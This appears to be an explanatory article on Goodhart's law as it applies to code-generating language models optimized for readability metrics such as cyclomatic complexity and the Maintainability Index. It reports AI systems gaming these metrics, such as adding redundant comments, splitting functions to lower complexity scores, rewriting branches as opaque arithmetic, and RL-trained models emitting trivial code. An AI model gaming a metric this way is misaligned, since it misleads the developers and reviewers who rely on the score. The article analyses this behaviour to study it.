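# Goodhart effects when code generators optimize readability metrics

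## What readability metrics count and how code generators meet them

Readability is how easily a person can understand what source code does and change it correctly. Asking people to judge every change costs too much, so software teams score code automatically by counting its branches, lines, comments or style violations. These scores are called readability metrics, and most come from static analyzers, which inspect code without running it. The scores now influence code generators as well as human programmers. A code generator is a program that writes or rewrites source code. Today it is usually a language model, which may answer once or work as an agent that edits files and runs tools.

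Comments can raise a readability score without making the code clearer. Radon, the tool documented in *Introduction to Code Metrics*, rates Python code on a Maintainability Index from 0 to 100, and comments add to the rating. By the index's formula, an 18-line function that calculates a shipping fee scores about 58. Adding nine comments that each repeat the line below ("return the fee" above `return fee`) raises the score above 85, but the reader gets nine more lines to read and no new information.

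This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure that stands in for a goal tends to stop tracking the goal once someone optimizes the measure. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sorted the ways this happens into four variants in 2018. Metric gaming means raising a score through changes that do not serve the underlying goal, whether intentionally or not. A language model that adds the nine comments because a tool reported a low index has gamed the metric in this sense, even if it only followed its instructions.

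Researchers define "readability" differently. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code Understandability* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) distinguishes it from understandability, because developers may find code readable and still struggle to understand it. Other authors define readability as the mental effort needed to understand code. This broader sense is the one that matters to people who maintain the code.

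### Counting decisions

The shipping function will serve as a running example:

```python
def shipping_fee(order):
    if order.country == "US":
        if order.weight > 20:
            fee = 25
        elif order.express:
            fee = 15
        else:
            fee = 5
    else:
        if order.weight > 20:
            fee = 60
        else:
            fee = 30
        if order.express:
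            fee += 20
    if order.member and fee > 30:
        fee -= 10
    return fee
```

Cyclomatic complexity has long been the standard measure of how much a function branches. McCabe (1976), in *A Complexity Measure*, wanted a better limit on the size of a module than its number of lines. Companies of the time capped modules at 50 lines or two pages, yet a 50-line program made of 25 consecutive if-statements can have 33.5 million distinct paths, far more than anyone will test. McCabe drew a program as a graph, with blocks of straight-line code as nodes and the possible jumps between them as edges, and computed

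v = e − n + 2p

where e is the number of edges, n the number of nodes and p the number of separate routines in the graph. For a single routine this equals the number of decision points plus one, so nobody has to draw the graph. Straight-line statements add nothing, however many there are and however obscure.

McCabe counted a condition such as `if A and B` as two decisions, because one `if` nested inside another would do the same job. Radon also adds a point for every `and` or `or`, so it gives `shipping_fee` a score of 8. A tool that counts only branching statements gives it 7.

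Complexity limits vary more than counting rules. McCabe's project teams used a limit of 10, which he called "reasonable, but not magical", and exempted large case statements. Oxc's *eslint/complexity* documents a JavaScript linter rule with a default limit of 20 and justifies the rule by readability. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) asked language-model agents to stay at 6 or below. `shipping_fee` passes at 10 and 20 but fails at 6.

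Cyclomatic complexity ignores nesting. Campbell (2021), in *Cognitive Complexity*, a white paper from the software company SonarSource, compares two methods that both score 4. One adds up prime numbers with two nested loops, a condition and a jump to a label; the other is a flat switch that turns 1, 2 and 3 into words. Campbell's alternative, cognitive complexity, gives them 7 and 1. Its rules are these:

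- An `if`, a loop, a `catch` or a whole `switch` adds 1, plus 1 for every level of nesting around it.
- An `elif` or `else` adds 1 with no charge for nesting, because the reader has already taken in the `if`.
- Each run of the same logical operator adds 1, so `a and b and c` costs no more than `a and b`.
- Recursion and jumps to labels add 1. Early returns add nothing, and neither does a function definition.

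For `shipping_fee` the two counts run as follows. Lines that do not appear in the table add nothing to either.

| Line | Code | Cyclomatic | Cognitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `def shipping_fee(order):` | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | `if order.country == "US":` | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | `if order.weight > 20:` | 1 | 2 (one level deep) |
| 5 | `elif order.express:` | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | `else:` | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | `else:` | 0 | 1 |
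| 10 | `if order.weight > 20:` | 1 | 2 (one level deep) |
| 12 | `else:` | 0 | 1 |
| 14 | `if order.express:` | 1 | 2 (one level deep) |
| 16 | `if order.member ...` | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | `... and fee > 30:` | 1 or 0 | 1 |
| | Total | 8 or 7 | 13 |

Campbell designed the score to "incent good coding practices". Function definitions therefore add no points, since a well-named function lets a reader take in several statements at once. But moving a nested block into a new function removes its nesting points, whatever the function's name.

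Two tools can also calculate a metric of the same name slightly differently. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026), an evaluation of agent-written libraries, adds a point for every logical operator in its version of cognitive complexity, so `a and b and c` scores 2 there and 1 under Campbell's rules.

### Size, vocabulary and comments

Halstead volume measures code size in symbols instead of lines. The formula is V = N log₂ η, where N is the total number of operators and operands and η is the number of distinct ones. `shipping_fee` has 7 arithmetic, comparison and logical operators and 13 operands, which are the names and constants they act on. Of these 20 symbols, 13 are distinct, so the volume is 20 × log₂ 13, or about 74. Counting plain assignments and keywords as well would give a larger volume.

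The Maintainability Index combines volume, cyclomatic complexity and length. In its original form it is

MI = 171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 G − 16.2 ln L

where G is the cyclomatic complexity and L the number of source lines. `shipping_fee` gets 171 − 22.4 − 1.8 − 46.8, almost exactly 100. Microsoft's Visual Studio divides the result by 171, multiplies by 100 and cuts off negative values, which turns 100 into 58.

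Radon uses the same scale but first adds an optional comment term that comes from another version of the index:

50 sin(√(2.4 C))

Here C is the percentage of comment lines, which the formula treats as degrees and converts to radians. The nine redundant comments in the opening case equal 50 percent of the code lines, or 33 percent of all lines including comments. Depending on which percentage a tool uses, they add 49.6 or 46.3 points before rescaling and raise the index to 87.5 or 85.5. The bonus grows until comments reach about 59 percent, and no term in the formula depends on their content.

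The index's weights matter as much as the measurements it combines. Removing every decision from `shipping_fee` without changing its volume or length would raise the rescaled index by less than one point, while the nine useless comments raise it by more than 27. Radon's documentation calls the index "still a very experimental metric". Radon also grades leniently, giving an A to any score above 19, so the function had the top grade before anyone added comments.

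A length limit caps the number of lines in a function or file. Docstring coverage is the share of functions, classes and modules that have a docstring, the description at the top of a Python definition. A linter is a static analyzer that mainly checks style and common mistakes, and a lint count is the number of violations it reports. In *Understanding Python Linters through a Comprehensive and Systematic Empirical Study*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted 1,551 rules across five Python linters, 383 of them on style conventions such as whitespace and naming. A learned readability model is trained on snippets that people have rated, and it predicts the rating that people would give. An LLM judge is a language model asked to rate the code.

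Many projects combine several of these into one score. *LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics* (2026) defines a "structural simplicity" score that starts at 1 and loses up to 0.50 for cyclomatic complexity, 0.30 for nesting depth and 0.20 for function length. The penalties stop growing at a complexity of 20, a depth of 8 and a length of 200 lines. `shipping_fee` scores 0.71.

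Counting metrics cannot fully measure how easy code is to work with, because that depends partly on things outside the code. Alvarez Vecino (2026), in *Why LLMs can't make your code simpler*, gives an invented example of two classes, one for calling OpenAI's models and one for Anthropic's, that differ in a single line. Merging them reduces the line count and improves the Halstead volume and the Maintainability Index. But if the team expects to drop Anthropic next month, Alvarez Vecino would keep the classes separate and delete one file when the time comes. The metrics cannot reflect this plan because it exists only in the team's heads. A metric can still be useful as an indicator, and *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI* (2026) describes cyclomatic complexity as an indicator of structural complexity that nobody has validated as a measure of maintainability. Cognitive complexity has somewhat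 better support, since Muñoz Barón and colleagues found that it correlates with the time people need to understand code and with their ratings, though not consistently with whether they understand it correctly.

### Four places where a metric acts on a generator

A metric on a dashboard does little to the code. It starts to shape generated code when it enters the process that produces the code, and it can do so in four places:

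1. as an instruction in the prompt;
2. as a gate or an analyzer loop;
3. as the rule for selecting among several samples;
4. as a reward in training.

Optimization pressure, meaning how hard the process as a whole pushes the score, generally grows in that order.

An instruction gives the generator a target but no measurement of whether its code meets it. In *SWE-IF* (2025), a benchmark of instruction following, some prompts limit the number of branches per function, to two by default, and the Python linter Ruff then checks the code. `shipping_fee` has nine branches under the prompt's definition, which counts every `else`. Vaguer instructions can fail to improve the code at all. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) reviewed 628 studies, re-ran ten techniques, and found that on every model, asking for quality in a single call left complexity almost unchanged and increased the number of issues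 that analyzers reported.

A gate blocks or flags code whose score crosses a threshold. SonarSource uses cognitive complexity in the quality gates of its analyzer SonarQube. In an analyzer loop, the findings go back to the model, which revises the code until they disappear or a budget runs out. This increases the pressure to meet the metric. *From Cosmetic to Structural* (Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg, 2026) tests such a loop with CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 by the company CodeScene. An agent refactored 24,620 competition programs with and without the loop, which meant changing their structure but not what they do. With the loop, the share of refactorings that both passed the tests and improved the score was 21 to 26 percentage points higher, but the agent used three to five times as many tokens. Because the same score provided the feedback and measured the result, the paper describes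 an improvement under CodeScene's rules and doesn't claim that the code became more maintainable in general.

Chapados and colleagues gave coding agents a list of functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 6 after each turn that changed code. They then measured "erosion", the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions scoring above 10, with longer functions weighted more heavily. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rebuilt 25 Python libraries from their specifications, erosion was 0.13 with these lists, compared with 0.25 with a general reminder to write maintainable code. The total number of branches, however, rose by 1 percent, because the agent had mostly spread the same decisions over more functions. When the researchers recomputed erosion with every single-caller function merged into its caller, most of the improvement disappeared.

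That is not yet evidence of gaming. Of the 20 largest reductions that the authors reviewed by hand, 17 divided the code into named, testable concepts. This may well help a reader, but nobody tested whether it did. On another benchmark, where agents repeatedly extend their own programs, the reports also cut total branching by 14 to 21 percent for three of the four models. Still, a complexity score can fall by a large amount even when the program's logic is no simpler.

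Selection gives the generator no information about the metric. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n versions and a ranking rule keeps the one with the highest score. If the score comes from an analyzer, the chosen version may have scored well for reasons unrelated to readability, and a larger n makes a high score by accident more likely. Kadam compared this method with others at equal budgets of four, eight and sixteen calls.

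A training reward changes the model, so its habits carry over to code that no analyzer will score. In *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, Robeyns (2025) assembled a library of code-quality measures and used it as a reward in GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts a model towards its higher-scoring answers. The trained model matched or beat the control on correctness. Other reward designs have turned out worse. Some reinforcement-learning policies in the studies Kadam reviewed learned to emit trivial code.

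The order of pressure is only approximate, because pressure also depends on the number of rounds, samples or training steps. In Kadam's equal-budget comparison, the analyzer loop beat best-of-n sampling on the analyzer's own issue counts, although it comes earlier in the list. This is probably because a loop shows the model exactly which lines to change, whereas selection can only choose among versions the model would have written anyway. The loop's advantage did not extend beyond those counts, and an LLM judge rated its code lower for every model.

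## How well the metrics track human understanding

Whether a readability metric is a reasonable target depends first on how closely it tracks human understanding of code written without the metric in mind. To test this, researchers give people pieces of code to work on, measure how well they understand each piece, and check whether the pieces with worse scores were harder to understand. The results depend heavily on how the researchers measure understanding.

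### Measuring comprehension

*40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner, 2022) maps 95 experiments published between 1979 and 2019. Some asked participants only to read code, while others had them fix a bug or extend the program. Experimenters measured comprehension by counting correct answers, timing the work, asking participants how well they thought they had understood, or recording physiological signals. The field has no settled definition of comprehension, so each experiment in effect defines it by its measure. Hofmeister and colleagues, for instance, timed professional C# developers as they looked for a defect in a snippet. The developers were faster when variable names were whole words rather than letters or abbreviations.

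The newest measures are physiological. *Source Code Comprehension* (2023) describes experiments with fMRI scanners, which track blood oxygenation to show which brain regions are active while someone reads code. EEG measures brain activity with electrodes on the scalp. Eye trackers are cheaper, and *NRevisit* (2025) uses one to count how often a programmer's gaze returns to each region of the code. These counts had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.99 with cognitive load, or mental effort, as measured by EEG (on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation). In *Can EEG Be Adopted as a Neuroscience Reference*, EEG readings agreed with 26 programmers' answers to a workload questionnaire, but on some programs both the readings and the answers differed considerably from complexity metrics.

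The measures disagree partly because people trade speed for accuracy. A reader who finds a snippet difficult can spend longer on it and still answer correctly, so the difficulty affects the time but not the score. Time also depends on the reader. Chin and Holmes (2026), in *Put The "Code" Back In "Code Comprehension Study"*, point to experiments by Simone Scalabrino's group in which professionals took longer than students and performed better. Ratings can also differ from measured understanding. Börstler and Paech found that comments made people rate code as more readable but did not help them understand it, and when Sampaio and colleagues repeated the experiment, they found the opposite.

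Results can also depend on the kind of question asked about the same code. Muñoz Barón and colleagues describe a study by Kasto and Whalley of an introductory Java exam. Cyclomatic complexity and nesting depth correlated with students' performance when they traced code by hand and gave its output, but not when they explained in plain English what the code did. Someone who has to change a program needs both skills.

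The choice of code can also distort a result. Feitelson (2021), in *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension*, describes an experiment with six real library functions. Participants saw the functions either with their original variable names or with the names replaced by a, b, c and so on. For three of the functions, the names made no significant difference to the time taken, and every mistake occurred in a version with the original names. Those names had misled readers, though the original developers presumably chose them in good faith.

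Human readability ratings are also noisy. *Personalized Code Readability Assessment* found that up to a third of developers' readability evaluations in the available datasets were self-contradictory. *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (2024) notes that in earlier studies an individual annotator's ratings correlated at only about 0.5 with the group's average. A metric that correlates at 0.5 with the average ratings therefore predicts them roughly as well as an individual annotator does.

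### Cognitive complexity against 24,000 evaluations

The broadest test of a single metric is the meta-analysis of cognitive complexity by Muñoz Barón and colleagues. They searched the literature for experiments in which people had to understand code, and found ten whose snippets and data they could obtain. These experiments, none of which had examined cognitive complexity, included 427 snippets in Java, C, C++, C#, Scala and JavaScript and about 24,000 individual evaluations. The researchers calculated each snippet's cognitive complexity with SonarQube and averaged its human measurements. They then correlated the two within each experiment and pooled the correlations.

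| Human measure | Sign expected if the metric works | Experiments | Snippets | Pooled correlation | Range across experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | positive | 9 | 327 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Correctness | negative | 6 | 269 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
| Ratings of ease | negative | 4 | 203 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Time and errors combined | positive | 6 | 269 | 0.40 | −0.10 to 0.68 |
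| Brain activity (fMRI) | negative | 1 | 12 | 0.00 | −0.20 to 0.20 |

For fMRI, the range covers three brain regions in one experiment. The combined measure multiplies a snippet's relative time by its relative error:

(time / longest time) × (1 − correctness / highest correctness)

A correlation of 0.54 is large by the usual standards of behavioural research. If cognitive complexity and comprehension time are both normally distributed, then of two randomly chosen snippets, the one with the higher cognitive complexity takes longer to understand about 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. That is useful for deciding which functions to review first, but the metric still misorders about one pair in three.

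The time correlation also describes averages over many readers. Averaging cancels out differences in skill and attention, so the score predicts how long one person will take less well than 0.54 suggests. The pooled correlation with correctness is close to zero, and in at least one experiment people answered more accurately on the snippets with higher complexity scores.

The evidence also comes mostly from code that SonarQube would accept by default, because almost all the snippets had low cognitive complexity. Medians in the ten datasets were between 1 and 7.5, and only two datasets contained any snippet above 15, SonarQube's default limit for a function. Muñoz Barón and colleagues could not recommend a threshold. `shipping_fee`, at 13, is more complex than anything in seven of the ten datasets.

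### A hundred and twenty-one metrics, and readers in a scanner

Muñoz Barón and colleagues contrast their result with a less encouraging one from *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, by Scalabrino and colleagues. In that study, 63 professional developers read Java methods from a set of 50, rated whether they understood them, and answered questions. The researchers tested 121 metrics, including lines of code, cyclomatic complexity, the readability of comments, and the developer's own experience. Only one metric correlated with the time developers took, at 0.11, and eight correlated with their ratings, the strongest at −0.13. Chin and Holmes add that a participant's experience predicted the outcome better than any feature of the code.

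Part of the gap between 0.11 and 0.54 probably comes from the unit of analysis. A metric such as the developer's experience varies from reader to reader, so testing it requires individual answers, which are much noisier than averages over a snippet's readers. The meta-analysis also pooled many experiments with simpler code. Both numbers are valid, but when predicting how hard one function will be for one colleague, the expected correlation is closer to the lower one.

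Combining metrics helps a little. Trockman and colleagues reanalysed data from Scalabrino's group with different statistical methods and found a small but significant correlation between code features and understandability. Simões and Venson (2025), in *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation*, write that Scalabrino's own combined models can distinguish clear code from unclear code to some extent, but not well enough for practical use.

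The fMRI row in the table comes from an experiment by Norman Peitek and colleagues, in which students worked out the output of 12 short Java snippets in a scanner. The researchers looked at brain regions that become less active as a person concentrates harder, and compared the drop in activity with several metrics. Higher values of Halstead's measures and DepDegree, which counts dependencies between the statements that set a value and those that use it, went with more concentration, as expected of a complexity metric. Lines of code had the weakest relation. Higher cyclomatic complexity went with less concentration.

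Peitek and colleagues warned against reading much into this, because the sample was small and they had not designed the snippets to test metrics. With 12 snippets, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.57 and 0.57, so the cognitive complexity result for brain activity is not evidence in either direction. A separate experiment by Peitek's group, which Chin and Holmes include in their review, tested 19 students on snippets of up to 30 lines. It found that more code made comprehension worse, while complexity made no difference to comprehension but was associated with higher cognitive load.

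### How much of the signal is length

Long functions usually contain more branches, symbols and nesting than short ones, and they take longer to read. A complexity metric can therefore correlate with reading time merely because it tracks length. Chin and Holmes compared complexity metrics with length in 604,000 methods from 49 large open-source projects in five languages. Length accounted for 83 percent of the variation in Halstead volume and 71 percent of the variation in cyclomatic complexity. They did not measure comprehension, and inferred only that reviewers must have understood the code well enough to accept it.

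The standard remedy is partial correlation, which removes the influence of a third variable. *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) calls it the gold standard for validating metrics. For a metric m, a human measure h and length l, the partial correlation is

r(m,h | l) = (r(m,h) − r(m,l) × r(h,l)) / √((1 − r(m,l)²) × (1 − r(h,l)²))

Suppose that a metric correlates with reading time at 0.54 and with length at 0.84, the square root of the 71 percent of variance in cyclomatic complexity that Chin and Holmes found length explains. If length correlates with reading time at 0.6, the metric's partial correlation with reading time is 0.08, and it adds almost nothing to a line count. If length correlates with reading time at only 0.3, the partial correlation is 0.56, and the metric adds substantial information. Muñoz Barón and colleagues report correlations without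 controlling for length, so their result leaves open how much of the link with reading time is due to code structure.

*Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* recounts that El Emam and colleagues found that most of a well-known family of class metrics no longer predicted which classes contained faults once they controlled for size. They called such a metric "effectively a proxy for size". Faults differ from misunderstanding, but researchers had used those metrics for years before anyone checked whether size explained their predictions.

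Length is also hard to study because experiments usually hold it nearly constant. Participants have limited time, so they see only a few short snippets. None of the experiments that Chin and Holmes reviewed showed a participant more than 16. Java methods in their data averaged 450 characters, and the average of a 16-method sample would typically be about 134 characters above or below that. This makes results inconsistent. Three teams analysed ratings of the same 100 Java snippets, all between 4 and 11 lines long. One blamed wide lines and many identifiers for poor readability, one found that length, Halstead volume and the disorder of the text predicted ratings better, and one found an effect only for assignments and identifiers.

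### AI-written code and AI judges

Language models write code that differs from human code, so metrics that people validated on human code may behave differently on model code. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, took 787,562 functions that people had written in Python, Java and C and had three families of models write each function again from its description. The models' versions had roughly half the lines and half the cyclomatic complexity, and between a third and a half of the Halstead volume. Once the researchers controlled for size, the complexity metrics did little to distinguish human from AI code, but naturalness, their measure of how predictable the text was, still distinguished them.

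The paper relates structure to the defects and vulnerabilities that analyzers detect. It adds evidence that size drives complexity scores, but it does not show how people experience the code, because no one rated how understandable the functions were. The shorter functions were not clearly better, since AI code in Python and Java also had more security findings, and more severe ones, than human code.

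*Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* compared existing readability models, which researchers had trained on ratings of human-written code, with the judgments of Java developers. The developers rated 120 methods that a language model had written to solve code-golf tasks, puzzles that programmers normally solve in as few characters as possible. The models' scores correlated fairly weakly with the developers' ratings, except for those of a model from Scalabrino's group, which correlated moderately. The paper concludes that such models need refining before anyone uses them to train a code generator to write readable code. Golf tasks are an unusual source of code, though, so the models may match developers' ratings better on everyday functions.

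An LLM judge might do better, since it can consider names and purpose. *Human-Aligned Code Readability Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ouédraogo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a benchmark called CoReEval. Ten models scored 656 snippets that developers or students had already rated, producing more than 1.4 million evaluations across many prompts and settings. The scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.25 for Java, 0.02 for Python and 0.00 for CUDA, a language for programming graphics processors. Interpreted as before, a correlation of 0.25 means putting two snippets in the right order about 58 percent of the time. The static model from Scalabrino's group reached 0.31 on Java, but its correlation with the LLM judges was only 0.09.

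The judges were also more lenient than people. They called 65 percent of snippets readable, while people called 44 percent readable and gave most of the rest a neutral rating. For CUDA snippets, the judges called 49 percent readable and people called 16 percent readable.

The narrow range of human ratings may explain some of the failure on Python, where people rated under 2 percent of snippets unreadable and judges had little difference to detect. It cannot explain the failure on CUDA, where people rated 31 percent unreadable and the correlation was still zero. The age of the judges matters more, because they included GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and several models with about seven billion parameters, all far behind current models. Judges also respond strongly to names and comments, as Simões and Venson showed by obscuring names and removing comments.

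More recent results are better. *Back to the Future* (Wang and Barr, 2026) presents a readability model with 11 features, five of which use a language model to measure how surprising parts of the code are in context. An unusual constant or an unexpected name raises the surprise. On 1,100 snippets rated by humans, the model's ranking correlated with the human ranking at about 0.63, compared with 0.54 for the best earlier model. When Wang and Barr made production code worse in 13 controlled ways, the score fell in 94 percent of Java cases and 88 percent of Python cases. GPT-6.1 Sol, used as a judge, did slightly better on this test, with about 95 and 93 percent.

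Plain issue counts have the highest correlation with human ratings of AI-written code. Kadam found that the number of issues an analyzer reported correlated at −0.81 with one rater's scores for 440 model outputs from the re-evaluation of quality techniques. At that strength, the count would put two outputs in the same order as the rater about 80 percent of the time. Having only one rater is a serious limit, because nobody can tell whether the analyzer matched readers in general or this reader's taste. A rater who dislikes unused variables and inconsistent style will agree closely with a linter. Still, the correlation is too strong to dismiss, and it suggests that an issue count can be a good guide to the quality of model output that nobody has yet revised to lower the count.

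### Ranking code and improving it

Kadam's analyzer loop, by contrast, lowered issue counts but got worse ratings from an LLM judge. The two findings can both be true because ranking code and improving it are different tasks.

A correlation between a readability metric and reading time across many functions is based on solutions to different problems. Hard problems tend to produce long functions with many branches, which people read slowly, so the metric and the reading time rise together. A code generator cannot simplify the problem itself, such as a shipping tariff with ten fees. It can change only how the solution is written, and the correlation across problems is weak evidence of how such changes affect readers.

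The more relevant evidence compares versions of the same code, and it is mixed. Fakhoury and colleagues collected commits in which developers said they were improving readability. Chin and Holmes report that four readability models did not detect the improvement, and Simões and Venson report that tools that detect style problems detected it better. Wang and Barr also compared versions, using 13 controlled changes, and their model did well. But they chose those changes because they make code worse. An optimizer searches for changes that raise the score, and some of those will not have been in any test.

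A metric can also go wrong at the extreme values that an optimizer seeks out. Wang and Barr discuss a well-known function that finds the day of the week. A Python version looks like this:

```python
def weekday(y, m, d):
    y -= m < 3
    return (y + y//4 - y//100 + y//400
            + ord("-bed=pen+mad."[m]) + d) % 7
```

The function returns the day of the week, from 0 for Sunday to 6 for Saturday, and is correct for any date in the modern calendar. The character codes of the letters in the string hold an offset for each month. Because the function has no branches, it gets the best possible scores for cyclomatic complexity (1) and cognitive complexity (0), while `shipping_fee` gets 8 and 13. Five developers gave the original the lowest possible rating, but four established readability models placed it between the 74th and 92nd percentiles. Few programmers write code like this in ordinary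 work, so it hardly affects a correlation, but pressure to remove branches can make a generator more likely to produce it.

Comments can signal complex code as long as nobody optimizes for them. Chin and Holmes found that methods with comments were longer than those without, and more complex even at equal length, presumably because developers explain the code that needs explaining. In Visual Studio Code, the median method without comments had 8 lines, compared with 23 for methods with several. Chin and Holmes suggest that static analysis tools use a higher length limit for methods with comments. This assumes that comments are meant to help. Two researchers checked a sample of 500 by hand and found only 12 leftovers, such as disabled code, but people had chosen to write the comments in that sample. Under the proposed rule, the nine redundant comments in the shipping function would raise its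 length limit.

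## Four ways an optimized metric parts from readability

Goodhart's law covers several mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, model them with a "regulator" who cares about the goal but can measure only the metric, and who accepts whatever scores above a threshold. For code, the regulator is the team or procedure that sets the readability metric and chooses among versions of a program.

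The four variants of Goodhart's law are regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Regressional and extremal effects can arise even when the regulator only selects among existing versions of the code. Causal effects arise when someone changes the code to change its score. Adversarial effects arise when an agent with a different goal acts on the metric.

### Regressional: selecting for error as well as readability

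Suppose a model writes 16 correct versions of `shipping_fee`, and an LLM judge picks the one it rates most readable. The winner is probably a little clearer than average, but it probably also has some feature that the judge overrates, such as a long docstring. Selecting for a score always selects for the error in the score too, and Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant of Goodhart's law unavoidable for any inexact metric.

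The expected gain in readability follows from the correlation. Let m be a version's score on the metric and g its readability, both in standard deviations above the average of the model's versions. If the two are jointly normal, so that a scatter plot of them forms an elliptical cloud, with correlation r, then

g = r m + e

where e has mean zero and is independent of m. The ranking rule uses only m, so it has no tendency to pick versions with a high or low e. On average, then,

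gain in readability = r × gain in the metric

If scores are normally distributed, the highest-scoring of 16 versions scores on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If the scores correlate with human ratings at 0.25, as LLM judges' scores did for Java snippets, that version is only 0.44 standard deviations more readable than average.

| Versions sampled | Average gain in the metric | Average gain in readability (r = 0.25) | Shortfall |
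|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.44 | 1.32 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.63 | 1.88 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.81 | 2.43 |

Choosing the better of two versions with a perfect measure of readability would gain 0.56, which is more than the imperfect judge gains by choosing from 16. Because most of the variation in readability is in e, the version the judge picks from 16 is also less readable than the model's average version about one time in three.

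The relevant correlation is among versions of the same function. The correlation of 0.25 comes from snippets that solve different problems, so it may be too high here. If a model's 16 versions are nearly identical, a standard deviation of readability is also tiny, and no reader would notice a gain of 0.44 standard deviations.

Regressional error alone does not make selection harmful. As long as r is positive, the top-scoring version is still the best guess, but it is a mistake to expect readability to improve as much as the score did. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) recommends a Bayes estimate, which pulls a high score back towards typical values. For normal distributions, this means multiplying the score by r.

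Improving the code itself takes a better metric. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, suggest combining several metrics of the same goal. Two metrics that each correlate with readability at 0.25 and have independent errors would together correlate at 0.34, and the gain from 16 samples would rise from 0.44 to 0.61. Combining complexity metrics would help less, because they depend on length and so share much of their error.

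### Extremal: code unlike any on which people tested the metric

The regression formula assumes that the relationship between metric and readability continues unchanged at extreme scores. Here is a version of `shipping_fee` for which it does not:

```python
def shipping_fee(o):
    u, h, e = o.country == "US", o.weight > 20, o.express
    f = u*(5 + 20*h + 10*e*(1-h)) + (1-u)*(30 + 30*h + 20*e)
    return f - 10*o.member*(f > 30)
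```

If `express` and `member` are true or false values, this function returns the same fees as the original. Like the `weekday` function, it gets the best possible scores, 1 for cyclomatic complexity and 0 for cognitive complexity. But the fee for heavy express parcels is easier to change in the original.

A function with a cognitive complexity of 0 normally contains no decisions. People read such functions quickly, which contributes to the correlation between low scores and short reading times. The arithmetic version still contains every decision, expressed as multiplication by true and false values. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a change in regime, meaning that the relationship between the metric and the goal differs between the region people observed and the region optimization reaches. They also describe a milder form, model insufficiency, in which the relationship is the same everywhere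 but people approximated it from too narrow a range.

Some models in the studies Kadam reviewed learned to write trivial code, which also gets extreme scores on readability metrics because a function that does nothing has no branches and breaks few rules.

### When a higher score means worse code

The damage from extreme selection depends on how often the metric makes very large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the metric as the goal plus an independent error, M = G + ξ, and calculate the correlation between M and G among the top scorers. If the goal and the error are both normal, this correlation shrinks towards zero very slowly, and the goal keeps improving. Majka and El-Mhamdi found the same when a normal goal and error depend on each other, as long as the goal varies more than the error. They call this case benign.

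The outcome can reverse if the errors follow a power law, meaning that the probability of an error larger than x falls only as a power of x. Very large errors are then rare but still occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when the error has a heavier power-law tail than the goal, the metric and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. If the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation among the top scores approaches 1.

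The reason is that large power-law errors tend to overshoot. If β is the exponent of the error's density, an error that exceeds x has an average size of x(β − 1)/(β − 2). Among versions with readability g that score above a high threshold t, the average score is therefore

t + (t − g)/(β − 2)

Among versions that pass the threshold, the average score falls as readability g increases. For example, if readability ranges from 0 to 1, the threshold is 4 and β = 3.5, completely unreadable versions that pass score 6.67 on average and perfectly readable ones score 6. An unreadable version needs a larger error to pass, and the larger this minimum error is, the more the actual error exceeds it on average.

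For a bounded goal like this one, stricter selection first raises the expected goal and then lowers it to the level of unselected versions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that selection can become counterproductive once the share of versions kept falls below √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between metric and goal. That share is 48 percent at a correlation of 0.9 and 14 percent at 0.99. Keeping the best of 16, or about 6 percent, would require a correlation of 0.998. These limits apply only to heavy-tailed errors.

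It seems to be an open question whether readability metrics have heavy-tailed errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examined two reward models, which predict how much people will like an answer, and found that their scores looked light-tailed. They also note that a bounded reward prevents the worst outcome. Most readability metrics are bounded at the good end. For example, cyclomatic complexity cannot fall below 1, and Radon's Maintainability Index cannot exceed 100. Scores without an upper limit, such as the number of issues fixed or lines deleted, lack this protection.

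A bound causes a different problem by letting functions tie. The arithmetic function, an empty function and a clear two-line function all have a cognitive complexity of 0, so optimizing the score does not favor the clear one. The errors probably also depend on readability, because a branch count misjudges obscure arithmetic far more than it does plain code. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the worst options have the heaviest-tailed errors and optimization makes the goal worse without limit.

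The remedy for extremal effects is to optimize less hard, or only over familiar kinds of code. Demski and Garrabrant discuss quantilization, which chooses at random from the top fraction f of a trusted distribution instead of taking the maximum. If the metric overestimates by c on average across the distribution, the chosen option's expected overestimate is at most c/f. In the example with 16 versions, choosing at random among the top four caps the expected overestimate at 4c, compared with 16c for always taking the best. However, quantilization gains less when the metric works well. The top four average 1.20 standard deviations above the mean on the metric, so at a correlation of 0.25 the gain in readability drops from 0.44 to 0.30 standard deviations.

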